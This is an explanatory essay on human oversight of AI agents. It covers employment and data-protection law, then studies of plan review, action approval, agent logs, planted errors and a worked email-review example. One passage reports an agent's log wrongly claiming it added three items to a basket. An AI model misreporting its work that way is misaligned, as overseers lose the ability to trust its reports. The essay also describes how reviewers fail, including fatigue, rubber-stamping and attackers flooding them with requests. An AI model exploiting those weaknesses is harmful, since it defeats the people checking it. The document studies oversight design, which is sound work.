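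The time she took is better evidence of how she reviewed the cases than her approval of them all, because it limits how much she could have read. Records of the files she opened would also help. The ICO expects organisations to keep a record of how a person was involved. In California, once officials show that an employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. If each dismissal counted as one violation, the penalty would be $30,000, which is small for a company with 2,000 warehouse workers, though a court could add punitive damages.

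### Whether the reviewer protects the worker

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies then legitimise faulty systems, because officials can say that a person will catch the errors, and can blame that person for any that are missed.

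Green wants agencies to show evidence that people can oversee a system before the agencies adopt it, and to submit their case to public review. He wrote about governments. His criticism applies to private employers more easily than his remedy does, because companies don't normally ask the public to approve their software.

The experiments on recruiters support Green's claim about what reviewers can do. The ICO's findings support his claim about legitimacy, because employers pointed to their managers as proof that the software wasn't making decisions. In the dismissal example, the company could likewise tell the 60 workers that an experienced manager had confirmed each case.

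Defenders of human review can reply that a named reviewer gives workers someone to appeal to. The man with the broken scanner can explain what happened, and software that only receives speed data can't take his explanation into account. Someone hearing his appeal also has an easier job than the manager did, because she has a single disputed case and the worker has told her what to look for. Catching the mistake therefore depends much less on her vigilance.

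This is a good argument for appeals, but a weaker one for requiring a person to approve decisions beforehand. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while an organisation is making a decision, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. In the UK, people have the right to request intervention only if nobody was meaningfully involved in making the decision. An employer that wrongly persuades a worker that a manager meaningfully reviewed his case might therefore deny him the later review, which is the more useful one.

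SB 947 also does little to support the argument for human review. The notice must name a person to contact, but only for information about the decision and the employee's data, and the law doesn't require that person to reconsider the dismissal. Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK's safeguards come closer to what defenders of human review have in mind, because they let people contest the decision.

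### Email and advertising

Most of the work done by email and advertising agents falls outside these rules. A purchasing clerk's agent that moves a delivery from Tuesday to Friday makes no significant decision about a person, so Article 22 and its UK replacement don't require anyone to approve the message. Drafting a reply or sorting an inbox isn't normally a high-risk use under the AI Act. SB 947 bans a few uses, such as inferring an employee's protected status, but it requires human review only for discipline and dismissal. Its definition of an automated decision system also excludes spam filters. People who use an agent for purely personal purposes, such as managing a private inbox, have no duties as users under the AI Act.

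Whether these laws apply depends on what a message does, even if the tool that sends it is called an email assistant. An HR agent that emails applicants to reject them, or tells an employee that she has lost her job, may be making or carrying out a decision that these laws cover.

Most ordinary advertising also falls outside these laws. The ICO's guidance says that recommending videos to a viewer is unlikely to affect them significantly, and the same is presumably true of showing someone an ad for a garden bench. But an automated offer of a higher credit limit, or a discriminatory price, could count as a significant decision. The AI Act also treats systems used to target job ads as high-risk. These rules would not help the tights company Snag, because it objected to what Meta's software did to its pictures, not to a decision about a particular customer.

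Other data protection duties still apply to these agents if they use personal data. In a report on 13 November 2026, the ICO indicated that meaningful oversight of an advertising system requires more than checking its results afterwards, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026). Organisations should know what goal they have given the system, what data it can use, what it may do and when a person can step in. This is closer to how marketers work than approving each ad would be, but it doesn't require them to make any particular decision themselves.

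The ICO has similar expectations of agents that send emails or make purchases. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO wants companies to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to match permissions and approval thresholds to the risk. It also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. The ICO accepts that more prompts and notifications would add friction but thinks they may be necessary. Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, writes in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026) that the regulator plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

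## Designs meant to keep human review effective

A law can require human review, but whether the reviewer catches errors depends largely on how her employer and the agent's developer set up her job. Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that employers and developers currently set it up badly and that "oversight degrades the overseer", and also listed designs that might help. Researchers have tried some of these designs with people using agents and others only with older software, while a few remain proposals.

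### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

The argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can test in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so a person has to supervise it while it runs.
2. That person must follow plans, tool calls and explanations that arrive faster than she can read them, while also trying to get her own task done.
3. She starts to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation, and approves requests out of habit.
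4. Because the agent does the work, she gets less practice and loses the knowledge she needs to judge it.
5. If developers train the next agent on her approvals, they reward whatever she finds easy to approve, such as short and confident summaries.

The first three steps have good support, including Anthropic's experiment in which most testers approved a dangerous command. The fourth has weaker support, because the evidence of skill loss is mixed for experts and comes mostly from people who used AI to do a task rather than supervise an agent. A senior clerk who regularly corrects a junior's letters may become a better judge of letters. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters given the poorer algorithm improved with practice. Supervision may therefore weaken people's skills mainly when it requires too little effort, which would be a reason to redesign it.

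Mitchell and colleagues call the fifth step a potential loop and give no example of an agent that got worse this way. They do cite evidence that people prefer models that flatter them, so approval could plausibly reward the wrong behavior.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a longer plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to expect slow adaptation, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code already seem to supervise it differently from beginners.

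Others object that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a tired reviewer can't make good use of an explanation, and that explanations can increase trust in a wrong answer.

The last objection is that people won't need to supervise agents once developers have trained them to do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated. It is harder to answer a more modest version of the objection, that even an imperfect agent, perhaps with an automated check, can be good enough that human review adds too little to be worth the time.

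### Reviewing a plan before the agent starts

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans, so people seem willing to object at this stage. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether reviewing plans improves the result. The researchers gave people recruited online six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking a flight, and analysed the results of 248 participants. An agent wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as it came up, some could do both and some neither.

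In the currency task, the agent had to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. Its plan put both transactions into one step, but the software could perform only one action per step, so the plan never worked as written. Between 80% and 89% of participants who could not edit the plan trusted it. When participants could edit it, only 10% to 13% ended up with both transactions done correctly.

The flaw was hard to see because the plan made sense in plain English and broke only a formatting rule from the tutorial. He and colleagues also counted trust in two other imperfect plans as misplaced. That seems too strict for one of them, a plan for paying off a credit card, because the agent got the right result 78% of the time when it ran the plan alone. The currency task is better evidence that people trust plausible plans that will fail.

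Editing could also make a good plan worse. The agent's plan for the alarm task was correct, and it succeeded in 89% to 95% of cases when participants could not edit it, but in 75% to 82% when they could.

Correcting actions during execution helped more, at least in one task. The agent planned a trip to Japan well but then often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Among participants who could intervene, 22% to 23% got a correct result, compared with 3% to 6% of those who could not. More than three quarters of those who could intervene still did not fix the trip. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54% with no involvement and 56% with involvement at both stages.

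Full involvement added about ten minutes to a study planned to take thirty, and participants found it more mentally demanding. The evidence comes from people working with an agent, but the agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model. A current model would probably write fewer bad plans, so users would have less to fix and would be more likely to make a good plan worse by changing it.

Plans also leave out details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later action. For example, a purchasing clerk who approves "offer the supplier another day this week" has not checked whether the agent will pick a day when the warehouse is full.

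### Following what the agent did

Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that can browse the web and write files, lets the user edit its plan, take over the browser at any point, approve risky actions and look through a record of what it did. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested the agent on 162 questions that required research or calculation. It answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with a simulated user available to help, although it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks.

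This suggests that a little well-timed help can improve results a lot, but it is weak evidence about human review because the simulated user was a language model that had a person's written plan for each question and never got tired. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, so some of the improvement may have come from it doing the work itself.

Twelve people also tried the system, running three tasks at once. They found it fairly easy to use, and some said its safeguards made them comfortable leaving it to work in the background. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) appear to describe the same sessions in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, since the tasks and several quotations match. They report that when participants asked how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.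 One person ordering pizza read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed this, though the browser showed only two.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, twelve people found errors faster with the new display, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. An employer who measured only speed and confidence would therefore think the new display had made reviewers better at their job.

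Longer explanations are unlikely to fix this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of programmers said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Showing the clerk the warehouse calendar beside each reply, so that she can check a date at a glance, would probably help more than a paragraph about why the agent chose that date.

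### Learning a user's rules from corrections

People often can't say what they want from an agent until they see it do something else. DoubleAgents (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for coordinating events by email, tries to learn from those moments. It turns a user's edits into written rules, email templates and "stop hooks", which are conditions under which the agent must pause and ask. For example, if a speaker asks to give a talk over Zoom and no rule covers this, the agent asks the organiser. If she says yes, her answer becomes a rule for later requests.

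Ten people used the system on two consecutive days to schedule a seminar with simulated speakers. They rated how comfortable they were letting it do various jobs, from 1 to 7.

| Job | Comfort at first | Comfort after two days |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | About 5.7 | About 6.8 |
| Drafting and sending emails | About 3 | About 4.3 |

Participants' comfort with letting the agent send emails asking for clarification did not change significantly. One participant explained that such emails usually fall outside the plan and the rules. It makes sense for users to keep control of these emails, because the agent has to identify what information is missing before it can ask a good question.

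The ratings measure comfort, and the study did not count how many mistakes people caught. One participant planned to spend less time checking replies individually the next day, and another had started to skim because the system flagged problems. Whether that is safe depends on how reliably the system flags them. In a separate test of 100 scenarios, the system correctly judged whether a message needed the user's attention 93% of the time. That figure does not separate unnecessary questions from missed problems, which matter far more to someone who no longer reads everything.

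Two organisers later used DoubleAgents for three real events, but they still approved every action. Each first spent at least two hours rehearsing with simulated speakers. One then invited only six people, so preparation took at least 20 minutes per guest, probably longer than writing the emails by hand. That preparation is easier to justify when the rules get more use. If the system saved the clerk a minute on each of her eighty daily emails, she would recover two hours in a day and a half.

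### Asking only about irreversible actions

An agent that asks permission for every action will often ask about trivial ones. Magentic-UI tries to avoid this by having its developers label each type of action in advance. The agent can scroll a page without asking but must always ask before uploading a file. Clicking a button could be harmless or serious, so a second model decides whether each click needs approval.

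The twelve users of Magentic-UI mostly liked this idea but disagreed about which actions should need approval. Some wanted prompts before payments, emails or subscriptions, while six thought adding an item to a shopping basket didn't need approval. These are opinions, and nobody measured whether fewer prompts led users to read the remaining ones more carefully. Anthropic's experiment suggests that a shorter list may not be enough.

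Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as limited, with each request using up some of it. In his model, asking for review more often improves oversight up to a point and then worsens it. An attacker could flood the reviewer with requests until she stopped reading them. Neither finding comes from a study with people, and Turan presents both as reasons to run one.

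This design saves the clerk almost no time. Every email her agent sends is irreversible, so it would have to ask her before sending each one. Asking afterwards would be no better, because it would only inform her of what the agent had done.

The alternative is to make the action reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs, recycle bins and actions carried out in stages. An email service could similarly hold each message for two hours while the clerk can still cancel it. This takes none of her time unless she checks the queue, but suppliers wait longer for answers. The recommendation is about agents, but it isn't based on a test of whether people use the delay to catch mistakes.

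### Asking for the reviewer's own judgement first

A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may anchor on it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers record their own view before the agent shows its recommendation. A clerk dealing with a complaint might write "refund, up to $50" and compare this with the agent's reply.

Most of the evidence comes from older decision aids, which give one recommendation at a time. According to *AI Watchdog*, designs that withhold information or make people commit to a judgement first have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations. But three designs meant to force people to think did not work in an experiment where 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of becoming violent. The designs did especially badly with participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

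Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested a gentler approach that is closer to work with agents. They had 214 people do writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both, and a comparison group did neither. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most without increasing mental effort, and doing both was no better. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which suggests that users' preferences are a poor guide to which design works.

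The AI in that experiment wrote text but did not act on anyone's behalf, so the result may not hold for an agent that sends email. Answering a question about one plan takes little time, but if the clerk has to decide on all eighty replies before seeing the agent's versions, she does much of the work she meant to delegate. Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people found the most effective designs frustrating. It seems best to reserve this method for a few decisions a day, such as large refunds or threats to cancel a contract.

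### Planted errors, rotation and unaided practice

Unlike the designs described so far, planted errors could show an employer how many mistakes a reviewer catches. The employer inserts an email with a known mistake among the real ones and records whether the reviewer stops it. If she approves it, the software does not send it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

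At one planted error a day, the clerk would see about 20 in a month, which would take about 20 minutes at a minute each. If she caught 14, her estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. That estimate is precise enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who reads nothing, but not to detect a small decline in the catch rate.

Planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use them to judge staff instead of improving the job. Mitchell and colleagues also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. A clerk might learn to spot the planted emails but still miss the real mistakes, particularly if the planted ones are cruder.

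Rotation moves people between reviewing an agent and other work, including the same work without AI. Its main advantage is that it happens on a schedule, so it doesn't depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired. But someone who takes over in the middle of the day has to find out what the agent has been doing. The operators Bainbridge described came in fifteen to thirty minutes early for this reason. If a reviewer needs as long, two changes a day could take up to an hour.

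Practice without AI is simpler to arrange. One day a month would take about 5% of working time, plus the time the agent would have saved that day. Such practice probably helps new staff most, because they have not yet learned to judge a reply on their own.

Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research to support planted errors, rotation and unaided practice, but they report no trial of any of these methods with people who supervise AI agents.

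### An agent that sends 200 emails a day

Suppose the clerk's firm grows and her agent now sends 200 emails a day. She could approve each one, or she could approve a rule, such as "accept any change of delivery date within the same week if the warehouse calendar shows a free slot", and see only the exceptions. She could also have the software hold every email for two hours while she checks a random sample.

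To compare these, assume the following. All the figures are invented.

- On a normal day, four of the 200 emails contain a mistake that matters.
- Reading an email properly takes one minute and reveals 80% of mistakes. Skimming takes 15 seconds and reveals 20%.
- The rule covers 170 emails. The other 30 are exceptions, and they contain two of the four mistakes.
- On a bad day, the warehouse calendar fails, and 20 of the emails covered by the rule promise slots that don't exist.

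| Arrangement | Clerk's time | Mistakes stopped on a normal day, out of 4 | Chance of noticing the calendar failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each, reading properly | 200 minutes | 3.2 | Nearly 100% |
| Approve each, skimming | 50 minutes | 0.8 | 99% |
| Rule, with 30 exceptions read properly | 30 minutes | 1.6 | None until suppliers complain |
| Delay, with a random 30 read properly | 30 minutes | 0.5 | 93% |
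| Rule and exceptions, with a random 20 of the rest held and read | 50 minutes | 1.8 | 87% |

Reading everything properly works best, but it would take more than three hours a day, and few people could stay that attentive. If the clerk skims instead, she spends 50 minutes and misses most of the ordinary mistakes. She would probably notice the calendar failure eventually, but by then, on average, about four false promises would have gone out.

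The rule stops twice as many ordinary mistakes as skimming, in less time, because she focuses on the emails most likely to need her attention. This advantage holds only if the exceptions contain more than a quarter of the mistakes. The rule also gives her more agency than clicking "allow" 200 times. But she doesn't see when something goes wrong with the emails the rule covers.

Random sampling, by contrast, is a poor way to catch isolated errors, because thirty emails will usually contain none of the day's four mistakes. It is much better at revealing an error that the agent keeps repeating. If she finds a false promise in the sample, she can search the other emails, which the software is still holding, and cancel any that repeat it before a supplier reads them.

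Combining the rule with a delayed sample takes as long as skimming everything, but on these figures stops more than twice as many ordinary mistakes. The software would have to hold the 170 routine emails until she had checked her sample of 20; otherwise they could go out while she was at lunch.

The probabilities in the last column also hold only if her chance of noticing each false date doesn't depend on whether she noticed the others. If she relies on the same incorrect calendar as the agent, she could read all 20 emails carefully and still approve every one.
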